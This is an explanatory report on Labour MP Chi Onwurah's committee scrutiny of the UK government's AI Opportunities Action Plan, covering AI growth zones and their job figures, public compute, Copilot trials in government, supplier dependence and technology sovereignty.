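# Chi Onwurah's scrutiny of the Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan

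## What is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and how can Chi Onwurah hold ministers to account for it?

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), or the Plan, contains 50 recommendations for growing Britain's AI industry and spreading the use of AI through the economy and public services. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology in Keir Starmer's Labour government, commissioned it in July 2024, soon after the general election. Its author was Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, and co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. In 2026 he also took a post at the AI company Anthropic. The government published the Plan alongside its response on 13 January 2025 and gave most of the work to Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

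Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, chairs the House of Commons committee that scrutinised DSIT, so she had more responsibility than any other backbencher for checking the Plan's results.

### What the Plan promised

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* aims for Britain to invest in the foundations of AI, push its adoption across the economy with the public sector in the lead, and become "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

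The best-known promise concerns compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that AI models need for training and use. Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. This is a group of public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, that researchers and small firms can use. Kyle described the target to MPs more loosely, as a twentyfold rise in Britain's "sovereign AI compute capacity". The recommendation covers only the public machines, so private data centres do not count towards it. As a first step, the government promised a new supercomputing facility that would at least double the resource's capacity.

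The Plan proposed AI growth zones for private data centres, areas where the government helps developers with planning approval and access to power. The first was to be at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. A data centre there would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500, if the government could agree a partnership with a private company.

Clifford wanted departments to "scan, pilot and scale" in public services, which means looking for uses of AI, trying them cheaply, then spreading the ones that work. Twelve of the 50 recommendations set out how to do this. One is for a buying process that funds small pilots quickly and adds controls only as the sums get larger. The last of the 50 is for a new unit to back British companies at the frontier of AI. The government said such a unit could help firms get compute and data, bring talented people to Britain,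 and build links with the national security agencies.

The Plan also covers skills, public data sets and regulation. In reply to its recommendation on AI safety research, ministers said they would consult on legislation for the most powerful models, but no bill has appeared yet.

### Did the government accept all 50 recommendations?

Kyle told the Commons that the government was "accepting all 50 recommendations", according to the Hansard record on Parallel Parliament (2025), but the table in the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) marks only 47 as "Agree". It marks two as "Partially agree", one on creating a copyright-cleared data set of British media and the other on using the immigration system to attract graduates of the world's top AI universities. For the recommendation to reform the copyright rules on text and data mining (copying large amounts of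 material for analysis or AI training), the table records only that the government had launched a consultation. The law firm Wiggin gives the same count in *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*.

Three exceptions out of 50 is a small overstatement, but the wording of the 47 agreements matters more, because in several of them the government agreed to less than Clifford asked for. He wanted a long-term infrastructure plan "backed by a 10-year investment commitment", and the government offered a compute strategy and a ten-year roadmap without mentioning ten years of funding. He wanted ministers to require all regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation. The government said departments would request these reports, and only from regulators with significant AI activities. It answered six recommendations on public and private data sets with identical promises that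 DSIT would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation".

The other gap was funding. Alan Mak, the Conservative spokesman, complained on the day that the Plan came with no new funding and asked when Kyle would publish his spending plans. He reminded Kyle that Labour had cut £1.3 billion in July 2024 from a planned supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. Kyle replied that the Conservatives had announced the supercomputer without allocating the money. He gave no date or sum for the new commitments, and the written response left much of the detail to the 2025 Spending Review.

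Still, the response made it easier to check the government's progress. Every row in the table has some kind of delivery date, 14 mention spring 2025, and nearly all name DSIT as responsible for at least part of the work. A year later, the UK government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. That count may be based on the commitments in the response, and a promise to explore something is much easier to meet than the original recommendation.

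### What a committee chair can and cannot do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a department's policy and spending. Onwurah's was the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Committee). It monitored DSIT and its public bodies, and also had to ensure that decisions across government rest on solid scientific evidence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*.

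Onwurah has chaired the committee since 2024. She is a chartered engineer who spent about 20 years in industry and six years at Ofcom, the communications regulator. Parallel Parliament's *Chi Onwurah* lists her as an MP since 2010 and as Labour's shadow minister for science and research from April 2020 to May 2024. The same page lists 354 votes in the current Parliament, none against the majority of her party. She is plainly not a rebel, but her voting record doesn't measure how hard she questions ministers, since committees do their work away from party votes.

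Her most visible tool is the public hearing, or oral evidence session. The chair usually opens and then hands over to colleagues, so a question in the transcript belongs to the member who asked it, not to the whole Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She can also write to ministers. In September 2026, she sent the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a list of questions that the Committee published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She gave him two weeks to answer and told him that she intended to publish her letter and his reply, so the public could see if he answered poorly or not at all.

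Reports carry more weight than a chair's own statements because the Committee agrees them across party lines. The chair can present a report to the Commons for up to ten minutes and take questions on it, as Onwurah did on 9 July 2026. She may also be called to speak early when a minister makes a statement in the chamber. On the day of the Plan's launch, the Deputy Speaker called her straight after the exchange with Mak, ahead of the Liberal Democrat spokesperson.

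None of this can force a minister to change policy. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) lists the government's October 2026 responses to a Committee report on digital government. Ministers agreed to write a strategy for ending "vendor lock-in", or being stuck with one supplier. They declined to say which departments had failed to adopt basic data hygiene practices, and said their financial systems could not produce annual figures for spending on digital transformation. The Committee could publicise those refusals and write again.

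### Where Onwurah started from

Kyle first appeared before the Committee on 3 December 2024, six weeks before the Plan came out. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), records that Onwurah declared an interest almost at once, because she and Kyle had worked together in opposition on some of the department's policies and ambitions, which she would now be scrutinising.

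She then asked him what the Committee should hold him to account for if he came back in six months. Kyle named directing research towards national priorities, digitally transforming government departments, and using technology to give citizens more power over the services they use. He hoped that the Committee would "recognise changes and steps in those directions". His answer was vague, with no figure or deadline, and it left out Clifford's forthcoming plan, which he had mentioned a moment earlier.

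After George Freeman, a Conservative member and former minister, asked about private investment in research, Onwurah added that the Committee would hold the department to account for the link between its £20.4 billion science budget and business growth. She said Britain was "great at having ideas but very bad at turning them into money and jobs".

On 13 January 2025 she was much gentler. She welcomed Kyle's leadership in accepting "every single one" of Clifford's recommendations, repeating his overstatement, and hoped he would be as receptive to her Committee's. She asked him to agree that people who thought the Plan irrelevant to growth had misunderstood both AI and business confidence. Kyle agreed, citing £14 billion of newly announced investment and up to 13,000 jobs, and said that "shovels will go into the ground quickly". He thanked the Committee for its service but promised nothing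 about its recommendations.

Other MPs asked harder questions that day. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, asked how ministers would choose the growth zones and protect public data. Kyle said he would announce a selection process within weeks, and that he wanted places damaged by deindustrialisation to benefit most. Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative, asked whether the Plan had made the copyright consultation pointless by endorsing its outcome in advance. Kyle denied that the government had made up its mind.

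Onwurah's tone had not changed by June 2025, when she wrote about the Plan in a New Statesman article, *Defining our optimal role in the global AI ecosystem*. She was "delighted" that the Prime Minister had put the full force of government behind the Plan, and thought Britain needed to "go hard and fast" to catch up with its competitors. She saw great scope for AI in the health service and in her own office, where she had long wanted secure tools to save her staff time. She had asked a written question about this in November 2024. She was a little more careful about the promised savings of up to £45 billion from digitising public services, a figure she attributed to the government.

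The article reflects two of her priorities, open-source AI and ethical deployment. She valued open-source AI, which others can inspect and build on, because she thought it allowed scrutiny and created opportunities for small firms. She also thought Britain should be known for deploying AI ethically. But she did not ask whether ministers had met the spring 2025 deadlines, which had passed by then.

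Onwurah wanted the Plan to work, and in these early months she tested it mainly by asking Kyle to say in advance what success would look like.

### The 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026 Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and, in one of his first moves, abolished DSIT, the department named in nearly every row of the government's response to the Plan. Its work went to the Cabinet Office, an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

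Onwurah again backed the aim but worried about the execution. In *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, Trendall (2026) reported that she called the ambition to embed science and technology across the economy "a good one", but thought the split could fragment policy and overload departments without the capacity for it. In June the Committee had found that an earlier reshuffle, which moved the Government Digital Service from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2024, had caused delays that "hamstrung" the government's plans for digital services. The Committee thought the Cabinet Office had been a better place for the service, but judged another move unrealistic so late in the Parliament. Burnham nevertheless moved it to the culture department.

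Onwurah wrote to the three Secretaries of State to ask which teams were going where, by when, and under which ministers. She set a deadline of 21 August (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*), and the ministers' joint reply is dated 8 September (Science and Technology Committee, 2026, *Machinery of government changes*). A week later, the Committee held a hearing on DSIT's break-up. No ministers were among the six witnesses, who came from think tanks, science bodies and the start-up sector.

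By then the Committee's position was also changing. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the Commons would agree new standing orders on 14 September. Under them the Committee would become the Science and Technology Committee, with an official remit covering only the Government Office for Science, as before DSIT's creation in 2023. A Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would be the lead committee for the new business and science department. Onwurah had asked in January why a Cabinet committee on digital and technology had replaced an earlier one on science and technology. Burnham had since scrapped the newer committee without restoring the earlier one.

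Onwurah kept the chair when her committee changed its name. The committee was publishing under its new title in October, and it scheduled a hearing on research funding for 17 November. It also received the government's reply on digital services and wrote to the Health Secretary to follow up one point in it. The narrower remit has evidently not confined the committee to the Government Office for Science.

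But it now has a rival with a stronger formal claim to scrutinise AI policy. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened an inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance on 13 October. The first hearing took evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, four large AI companies, the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes an open-ended investigation that will track the government's commitments and return to unanswered questions, which is much of what Onwurah had been doing since 2024. Narayan, the AI minister, has a post that spans the Cabinet Office and the department that Byrne's committee oversees. Onwurah can still write to him and invite him to give evidence, but she no longer chairs the committee primarily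 responsible for scrutinising his department.

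## Will AI growth zones and new computing power deliver what was promised?

AI growth zones are the most visible part of the Plan. By early 2026 the government had named five: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. It expected them to bring over 15,000 jobs and tens of billions of pounds of private investment. Developers have started work in at least two. But most of the jobs total seems to come from one developer's projection for one site, and OpenAI has paused the best-known project in the North East, where Onwurah is an MP.

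### How a growth zone works

In February 2025, councils, regional authorities and companies could register their interest in AI growth zones, and the formal application process opened on 30 April, according to the government's notice *AI Growth Zones* (2025). More than 200 registered their interest, Narayan (2025) told MPs in the answer *Artificial Intelligence*. In another answer, Narayan said that to qualify, a site had to be able to supply at least 500 megawatts for AI by 2030 and offer at least 100 acres of land by 2028.

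Private companies then build the data centres. The American firm QTS is the developer at Cambois, near Blyth in Northumberland, with money from the investment company Blackstone, and DataVita is the developer in Lanarkshire. The government's part is to make building quicker and cheaper. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained how on 13 November in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a command paper (a policy document that ministers formally present to Parliament).

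The paper focuses mainly on electricity. DSIT called slow grid connections the "single biggest blocker" for the zones. Connections are slow because far more projects, some of them speculative, are queuing for power than the grid can serve. DSIT proposed giving growth zones priority for capacity freed when other projects leave the queue, and reserving future capacity for them at particular connection points. It would also explore letting developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations. DSIT thought the whole package could cut the wait for power by up to five years.

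The second offer is cheaper electricity from April 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary legislation in time. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry elsewhere, which costs the system money. A large customer nearby can reduce those costs, and DSIT would pass the saving on as a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. A 500-megawatt data centre running at full capacity uses about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year, so the discount could be worth up to £61 million a year in the North East and £105 million in Scotland. DSIT's maximum is £80 million, presumably because it assumed a data centre runs below full capacity. The discount doesn't extend to Oxfordshire or Wales, which have three of the five zones.

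Ministers promised national planning guidance in favour of the zones and £4.5 million for specialists to help councils with complicated applications. They could also "call in" an application, taking the decision away from the council. These reforms apply in England. For Scotland and Wales, the UK government could only promise to work with the devolved administrations.

Each zone also gets up to £5 million at first for local skills, AI adoption and start-ups. English councils could gain much more, because they will keep all the growth in business rates (the tax on commercial property) from a zone for 25 years. DSIT estimated this would be worth £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

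DSIT promised that a delivery unit, giving investors a single point of contact, would formally launch in January 2026. In April, Narayan was still telling MPs that the department "will set up" it. After Burnham abolished DSIT, the government had still not confirmed which department would house the unit, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*.

### What Onwurah asked, and what Kendall answered

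Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the command paper on 1 December 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for AI and Online Safety*, 2025).

Onwurah returned to data centres on 8 July 2026, at a hearing with Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as Secretary of State the previous September. The subject came up nearly two hours into the session, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript shows Onwurah moving through it quickly.

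Onwurah first asked (Q101) about the national policy statement on data centres, which will guide decisions on the largest schemes. These can go through a national consent process instead of the local council. She asked whether the committee scrutinising the statement would have enough time and would see the results of the public consultation. Kendall answered only "Yes". It was her clearest commitment of the three, but Burnham abolished her department later that month, so it will be up to other ministers to honour it.

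Onwurah then pointed out that data centres directly create relatively few permanent jobs (Q102). She asked Kendall to say specifically how local people would benefit, so that they had a reason to support a data centre in their community. Kendall didn't dispute the point about jobs and offered no target for local ones. She described support for small businesses, apprenticeships and links with universities, and said that without the zones the market would put every data centre in London and the south-east.

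The question fits Onwurah's longer interest in regional growth. On 18 June she had presented *Flying blind*, the Committee's report on regional innovation, to the Commons. Hansard's *Regional Innovation and Growth* (2026) records that the inquiry behind it examined how research and new companies could contribute to growth across the UK. Dods Political Intelligence cited a review by the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth of enterprise zones, an older policy similar to growth zones that gave special support to businesses in chosen areas. The review found mixed evidence that local residents benefited and little evidence that surrounding areas did. Kendall's apprenticeships and university links may do better, but she gave the Committee no way to measure them.

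In her third question (Q103), Onwurah asked whether Kendall was confident that the promised investment would arrive, given that some data centres had not received theirs and had struggled to connect to the grid. Kendall said, "Yes, I am," then talked about the £5 million for each zone and the local taskforces. Those specific details were already in the November paper, and they have little to do with the grid or with whether private investment will arrive. Onwurah didn't press her and moved on to American ownership of cloud services.

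### Where the job figures come from

Onwurah had mentioned the data centre near Blyth approvingly in that exchange. Most of the government's job figures come from that project, and she had been one of the first to question them.

On 14 January 2025, the day after the Plan's launch, Onwurah submitted a written question about the government's claim that the Blyth investment would create 4,000 jobs. (Novara Media's *Keir Starmer Used Dodgy Figures to Claim 4,000 New Jobs* identifies her as the MP who asked.) In his reply, *Data Centres*, Bryant (2025) attributed the estimate to Northumberland County Council. He said the council expected over 1,600 direct jobs, including 1,200 in construction, and over 2,700 indirect jobs, such as those at suppliers. That leaves about 400 permanent jobs at the data centre, fewer than one in ten of the total. In its own announcement, the council gave a lower figure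 for indirect jobs, "up to 2,700" rather than Bryant's "over 2,700".

The campaign group Foxglove then asked the council where it had got the numbers, and the council named QTS, the developer. QTS was seeking planning permission at the time and had an obvious interest in a high figure, though the numbers could still be right.

The government based its promise of more than 5,000 jobs in South Wales on the figures for Cambois. In a freedom of information reply, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) explained that officials had scaled up the 1,200 construction and 400 operational jobs at Cambois because the South Wales zone would have a much higher capacity. They then applied a multiplier of about 1.5 to 1.6 to account for indirect jobs. The department described this as conservative and did not break down the South Wales figure.

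A rough split is still possible if South Wales, like Cambois, has three construction jobs for every permanent one. The split depends on what officials meant by "multiplier". Economists usually mean total jobs per direct job, but some mean only the extra jobs.

| | Cambois | South Wales, if the multiplier gives total jobs | South Wales, if it gives extra jobs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 1,200 | about 2,400 | about 1,500 |
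| Permanent | 400 | about 800 | about 500 |
| Indirect | 2,700 | about 1,800 | about 3,000 |
| Total | 4,300 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

So between 500 and 800 of the 5,000 jobs would be permanent posts in the data centres. Even that range may be too high. The department also cited an American estimate that a typical data centre employs 1,688 local workers during construction and 157 afterwards. At that ratio, South Wales would have fewer than 300 permanent jobs.

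In February 2026 an MP asked how the jobs were split in each zone. In *AI Growth Zones*, Narayan (2026) replied that the zones should create over 15,000 jobs in total, and that the government made no "specific assumptions" about the nature or location of the indirect jobs. He also gave no figures for construction or permanent jobs, which is hard to excuse because his officials had used separate figures for both in the South Wales reply two months earlier.

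The Cambois numbers may also be behind the jobs figure for Lanarkshire. EuropeanPowell's *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) reported that DSIT scaled down the North East figure to get 3,400 jobs there. EuropeanPowell is a critic of the zones who advised the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption on the research behind this claim. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales, from Oxford Economics. Ministers promised 3,450 jobs there, according to UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025). The published figures for these four zones total about 16,850 jobs, and if EuropeanPowell is right, roughly four-fifths of that total traces back to QTS.

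### OpenAI's pause in the North East

The North East zone has a second site, Cobalt Park in North Tyneside. The government announced the zone in September 2025, around the time of President Trump's state visit. Serle (2025), in *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, valued the zone at £30 billion and put the number of jobs at more than 5,000. Cobalt Park was to be a key site for Stargate UK, a data centre partnership between OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the British company Nscale.

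OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, citing regulation and the cost of energy. When MPs asked what this meant for the region, Narayan replied on 21 April that neither energy pricing nor regulation had changed since the zone's announcement, that Cobalt Park was in talks with other possible customers, and that the programme did not depend on any single investor. A week later, when asked how he would prevent further withdrawals, he said investment decisions were "a matter for private companies" and the government was still working with OpenAI.

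His first point is a weak defence, because OpenAI complained that energy cost too much and the discount meant to address this will not start before April 2027.

In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave more detail in *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026). Official documents showed no meetings between OpenAI or Nscale and the local authority in North Tyneside. Unnamed sources told the Guardian that the government had hurried the two companies into a partnership because it needed something to announce during Trump's visit. Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside. OpenAI didn't say whether anyone had visited, but repeated that it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs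 allowed long-term investment. The project was still on hold four days after the Guardian's report, when Kendall told Onwurah that she was confident about the promised money.

There are also doubts about how much money anyone had promised. According to EuropeanPowell, £20 billion of the North East's £30 billion was DSIT's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and no company had committed that money.

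The national totals are inconsistent too. Kendall told MPs in March 2026 that the five zones were "unlocking £40 billion of investment", according to Hansard. In April, Narayan put their potential at £28 billion, less than the advertised value of the North East zone alone. He may have left out the £20 billion estimate, but his answer has no breakdown.

### Where work has started

Cambois is making progress. QTS began preparing the site in October 2025, according to the North East Combined Authority's *QTS Launches Social Value Programme During Cambois Data Centre Enabling Works Celebration* (2025). In December councillors approved the first two of ten planned data halls (Holland, 2025, *Council's green light to £10bn data centre*). But the campus had received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the growth zone existed, so the zone can't have prompted QTS's decision to come.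 It could still help with the later halls, for example through cheaper power.

Lanarkshire is the government's best evidence so far. In August 2026 DataVita secured £300 million to expand one data centre and build a second, and its managing director said that work was well advanced and that customers had contracted for every megawatt. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) also reports that the National Wealth Fund, a public investor, guaranteed £202 million of the package. The public therefore carries a good part of the risk. The £300 million is less than 4% of the £8 billion or more that the Scottish government expects the zone to attract.

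Progress on the reforms themselves is harder to find. When an MP asked whether regulatory changes had taken effect inside the zones, Narayan answered in January 2026 by referring to the policies announced in November, but named none that was already in force.

By the autumn, the debate had shifted to local consent, an issue Onwurah had raised in a question in July. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October, found that 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas as AI growth zones. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new zones and data centres until the government sets strict criteria for them.

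Collins (2026) reported in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* that the government was by then considering a "covenant" that would force data centres to do so. This would answer Onwurah more concretely than Kendall did. But ministers do not intend to pause construction. In November the growth minister said that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

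### Public supercomputers

Progress towards the Plan's other computing target, a twentyfold expansion of the public AI Research Resource, is hard to judge. When asked in February 2026 how far the government had got in expanding Britain's computing power, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was investing up to £2 billion in public compute through to 2030. The money would pay for the twentyfold expansion and a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

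He was asked about progress but replied mostly with plans. He didn't say how much of the £2 billion the government had spent, how much capacity it had added since January 2025, or when the Edinburgh machine would open. MPs would need those figures to know whether the government is on course to meet its target, which is still more than three years away.

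## Can the state adopt AI without depending on a few large firms?

The Plan also told departments to use AI in public services, and they have relied heavily on large American companies. Ministers argue that these companies offer good prices and the best models, and that public investment will gradually give Britain more bargaining power. Onwurah supports using AI in government, but she wants ministers to say which technologies Britain must be able to run for itself. Ministers still had not done so in June 2026, when the US government abruptly barred foreigners from two of the most capable AI models.

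### The savings DSIT expected

Onwurah questioned Kendall about digital government on 3 December 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). Kendall appeared with Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant). In January 2025 the government had published a "blueprint" for digital government, which Onwurah thought lacked detail, and had promised a roadmap by the summer. She first asked when the roadmap would arrive (Q3). Kendall admitted the delay and said she wanted to publish it when it would get a good hearing. Onwurah pressed her to name a month, and Kendall agreed to January 2026 (Q4).

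Onwurah then asked about DSIT's commitment to efficiency savings of £32 million a year by 2028-29 (Q6). She calculated that this was less than 0.5% of the department's budget and thought it was hardly "a big advert for the power of digital transformation".

Her percentage is right, and she could have given a lower one. The £32 million in savings is 0.5% of £6.4 billion. Mian told the Committee later in the session that £58.5 billion of research money would pass through DSIT over four years, or about £14.6 billion a year. The savings are about 0.2% of that. But two-thirds of the research money goes to one funding body, UK Research and Innovation, and better software at DSIT won't do much to reduce it. DSIT's own running costs would be a fairer comparison, and £32 million would be a much larger share of those.

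Mian expected the savings to come mainly from merging the personnel, finance and communications teams of the bodies that DSIT was absorbing. Onwurah asked whether they would therefore come from mergers rather than digital transformation (Q8), and he said that "some" would come from better use of digital tools. When she suggested that he wasn't budgeting for those (Q9), he didn't contradict her. He said DSIT had been the first department to give all its staff Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, and that it was already saving them an average of about half an hour a day.

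### Does Copilot save half an hour a day?

Half an hour is nearly 7% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, so if Mian was right, DSIT should have been able to plan for larger savings. His figure is close to the best-known official estimate, which comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The experiment covered 20,000 officials in 12 organisations, including DSIT, over three months in late 2024. About 7,100 of them answered the survey, and they estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. They chose from ranges such as "more than an hour", and the experiment had no comparison group.

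The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) was more careful. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without Copilot, adjusted for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The estimate still relies on what staff reported, and the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who may have been unusually keen.

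Neither figure shows that departments got more work done. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked staff to keep a diary of the tasks they did with Copilot. The evaluators counted time as lost if someone didn't use the output or did the task only because they had the tool. They found small time savings on most tasks, especially writing, but scheduling and making images took longer. They found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. They interviewed only six of those colleagues, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

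Mian acknowledged that DSIT would have to look at "entire workflows" before it could turn minutes saved into efficiencies. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also supports Onwurah's point that the department had little to show so far. Yet in January 2026 the Government Digital Service's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* still described a £45 billion opportunity for savings and higher productivity across the public sector.

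### Poor data and a late roadmap

At the December hearing, Onwurah asked Kendall to assess the standard of data management in DSIT and across government (Q74). Kendall said she had spoken to officials and was keeping "a running watch". Onwurah interrupted to say that the Committee's exchanges with DSIT and the Cabinet Office had made the low standard obvious, and that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had also said the standard was low. She asked for a written assessment of how Kendall would improve data management to support the planned digital ID (Q75). Kendall replied that it was on her agenda.

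Data management matters for AI as well as for digital ID. Copilot searches any file a user has permission to open, and the Government Digital Service warned that it could reveal where staff have access to files they shouldn't. Ten months later, ministers still would not name the departments with poor data hygiene.

Kendall kept her promise on the roadmap, which the government published on 19 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *A roadmap for modern digital government 2025-2030* (2026). Ministers promised more AI tools for public services, a wider range of suppliers, and support for "sovereign capabilities in sensitive areas such as AI". Dunlop and Rowland of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argued in *The government needs to set out how it will achieve its vision* that the goals were appealing but that the government had not properly explained how it would achieve them.

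Trendall (2026), in *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?*, found that the government had missed its March date for a digital sourcing strategy, which would cover how it buys technology from suppliers. Officials were reviewing the strategy to fit "refreshed priorities" and had no new date.

### What the government gets from the large suppliers

Daniel Zeichner, a Labour member of the Committee, asked Kendall in December about dependence on major software companies (Q73). He reminded her that Emily Middleton, one of DSIT's own digital leaders, had told the Committee that the government wasn't getting the value for money it should. Kendall said the public sector spent over £20 billion a year on technology, and that a new central buying team would negotiate for the whole government.

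Mian gave two examples. A new agreement with Microsoft had brought "much lower prices" across its products, and departments had delayed renewing their contracts until they could get those prices. DSIT had also recently completed an agreement with Google on cloud services (computing and storage that customers rent over the internet), with the same aim. He gave no figures for either. He said the government was trying to spread its spending where more suppliers were available. For planning software, it was asking small companies to build prototypes and would base its purchases on them.

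Lower prices benefit taxpayers, but a better deal with Microsoft gives departments less reason to try other suppliers. Mian's account of departments waiting to sign suggests that few were thinking of leaving Microsoft.

The agreements with AI developers are looser. The government signed a memorandum of understanding (a statement of intent) with Anthropic in February 2025. In an answer that July, Feryal Clark, Narayan's predecessor as AI minister, listed it as progress on the Plan. In another answer, she said working with Anthropic was part of a strategy to strengthen Britain's "sovereign AI capabilities", because it let DSIT help shape important technology. OpenAI signed a similar memorandum in July 2025 that also covered possible investment in data centres, but the company has since paused its main British data centre project.

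So ministers were counting a partnership with an American company as a gain in sovereignty. This makes sense if sovereignty means influence over the companies that build the best models, but much less if it means being able to manage without them.

### What does technology sovereignty mean?

Technology sovereignty is roughly a country's ability to keep using and controlling the technology it depends on. Onwurah opened a debate on it on 10 March 2026 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, and spent much of her speech on the lack of an agreed definition. She quoted Kendall, who had told the Committee that sovereign capability meant having what Britain needed to become "a global leader in AI" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ian Murray, the digital minister, had said DSIT was working on a comprehensive definition. Onwurah had heard nothing more about it, although the government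 had launched a £500 million sovereign AI unit the day before the debate.

Onwurah made fun of a consultancy's definition, included in the House of Commons Library's briefing, of sovereignty as an organisation's capacity to make informed choices about its digital future. By that standard, she said, choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would count as sovereignty. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat on her committee, offered a more practical test, which was whether a foreign power could switch the technology off. Onwurah agreed that control mattered, but her favourite definition was that sovereignty is whatever a sovereign power says it is, which would be little help to an official choosing a supplier.

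Onwurah cited findings by the Competition and Markets Authority that Amazon had 40% to 50% of the British cloud market and Microsoft 30%. She also said that Britain had no large language model of its own, and that the Plan referred repeatedly to sovereign AI and sovereign compute without defining either. The US government, she said, could compel American companies to hand over data held in Britain. It could also put a British company on its "entity list", a trade blacklist, and so cut the company off from American chips, software and cloud services.

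Onwurah criticised Palantir, an American data analytics firm with NHS and defence contracts, more than any other company. She asked why core NHS data operations should run on Palantir's proprietary systems, and said the views of its co-founder Peter Thiel were at odds with British values. On defence, she cited reports that Palantir's main role was to integrate Anthropic's models. The US government had just declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so she asked whether Palantir would now break British systems that used those models. She did not criticise the government's agreements with Microsoft, Google, Anthropic or OpenAI in the speech.

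She proposed open-source software as a partial remedy. A customer can keep running it without the original supplier. She said none of the AI models then used in the public sector was open, and asked whether DSIT, which had to approve major IT purchases, required open source. She also wanted ministers to choose the areas of technology where Britain would try to lead, and to work with allies on the rest.

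### Ten questions for Narayan

Narayan answered some of her points in the debate. Onwurah (2026) wrote to him on 31 March with ten questions about the rest, and Narayan (2026) replied on 15 April.

A few of his answers were clear. He said the government did not regard technology companies as sovereign states and would publish a national cloud strategy in July 2026. It had no plans to publish central reports on whether departments followed open standards, the shared technical rules that make it easier to change supplier.

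Other answers were partial. Onwurah asked whether the government would measure how much of its infrastructure depended on foreign cloud services. Narayan said a new team was gathering data on where public services relied on "different types of technology suppliers", which might produce that figure but doesn't commit the government to producing it. She also asked what guidance there was on buying sovereign AI. He said officials chose suppliers on value for money, security and effective delivery, while the government kept its "access to the frontier". A new Sovereign AI Fund would let the government become an early customer of some British start-ups.

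He listed investments instead of answering the most important question, which was what minimum AI capability Britain needs. He also didn't say whether anyone in DSIT had discussed American legal powers with Microsoft, Amazon or Palantir. He explained at some length how British and American law protects personal data, but didn't mention the entity list, which Onwurah had named. He therefore addressed the risk that the US government might read British data, but not the risk that it might withdraw the technology.

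Onwurah published the exchange on her website. She welcomed Narayan's confirmation that companies were not states, but thought his letter read "more as a list of separate actions than as a coherent strategy". Her complaint holds, because he never said where Britain must be self-reliant and where it can accept depending on others, although the list format was partly her doing, since she had sent him a list of separate questions.

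### The "kill switch"

The risk that Narayan had passed over became real two months later, on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls.

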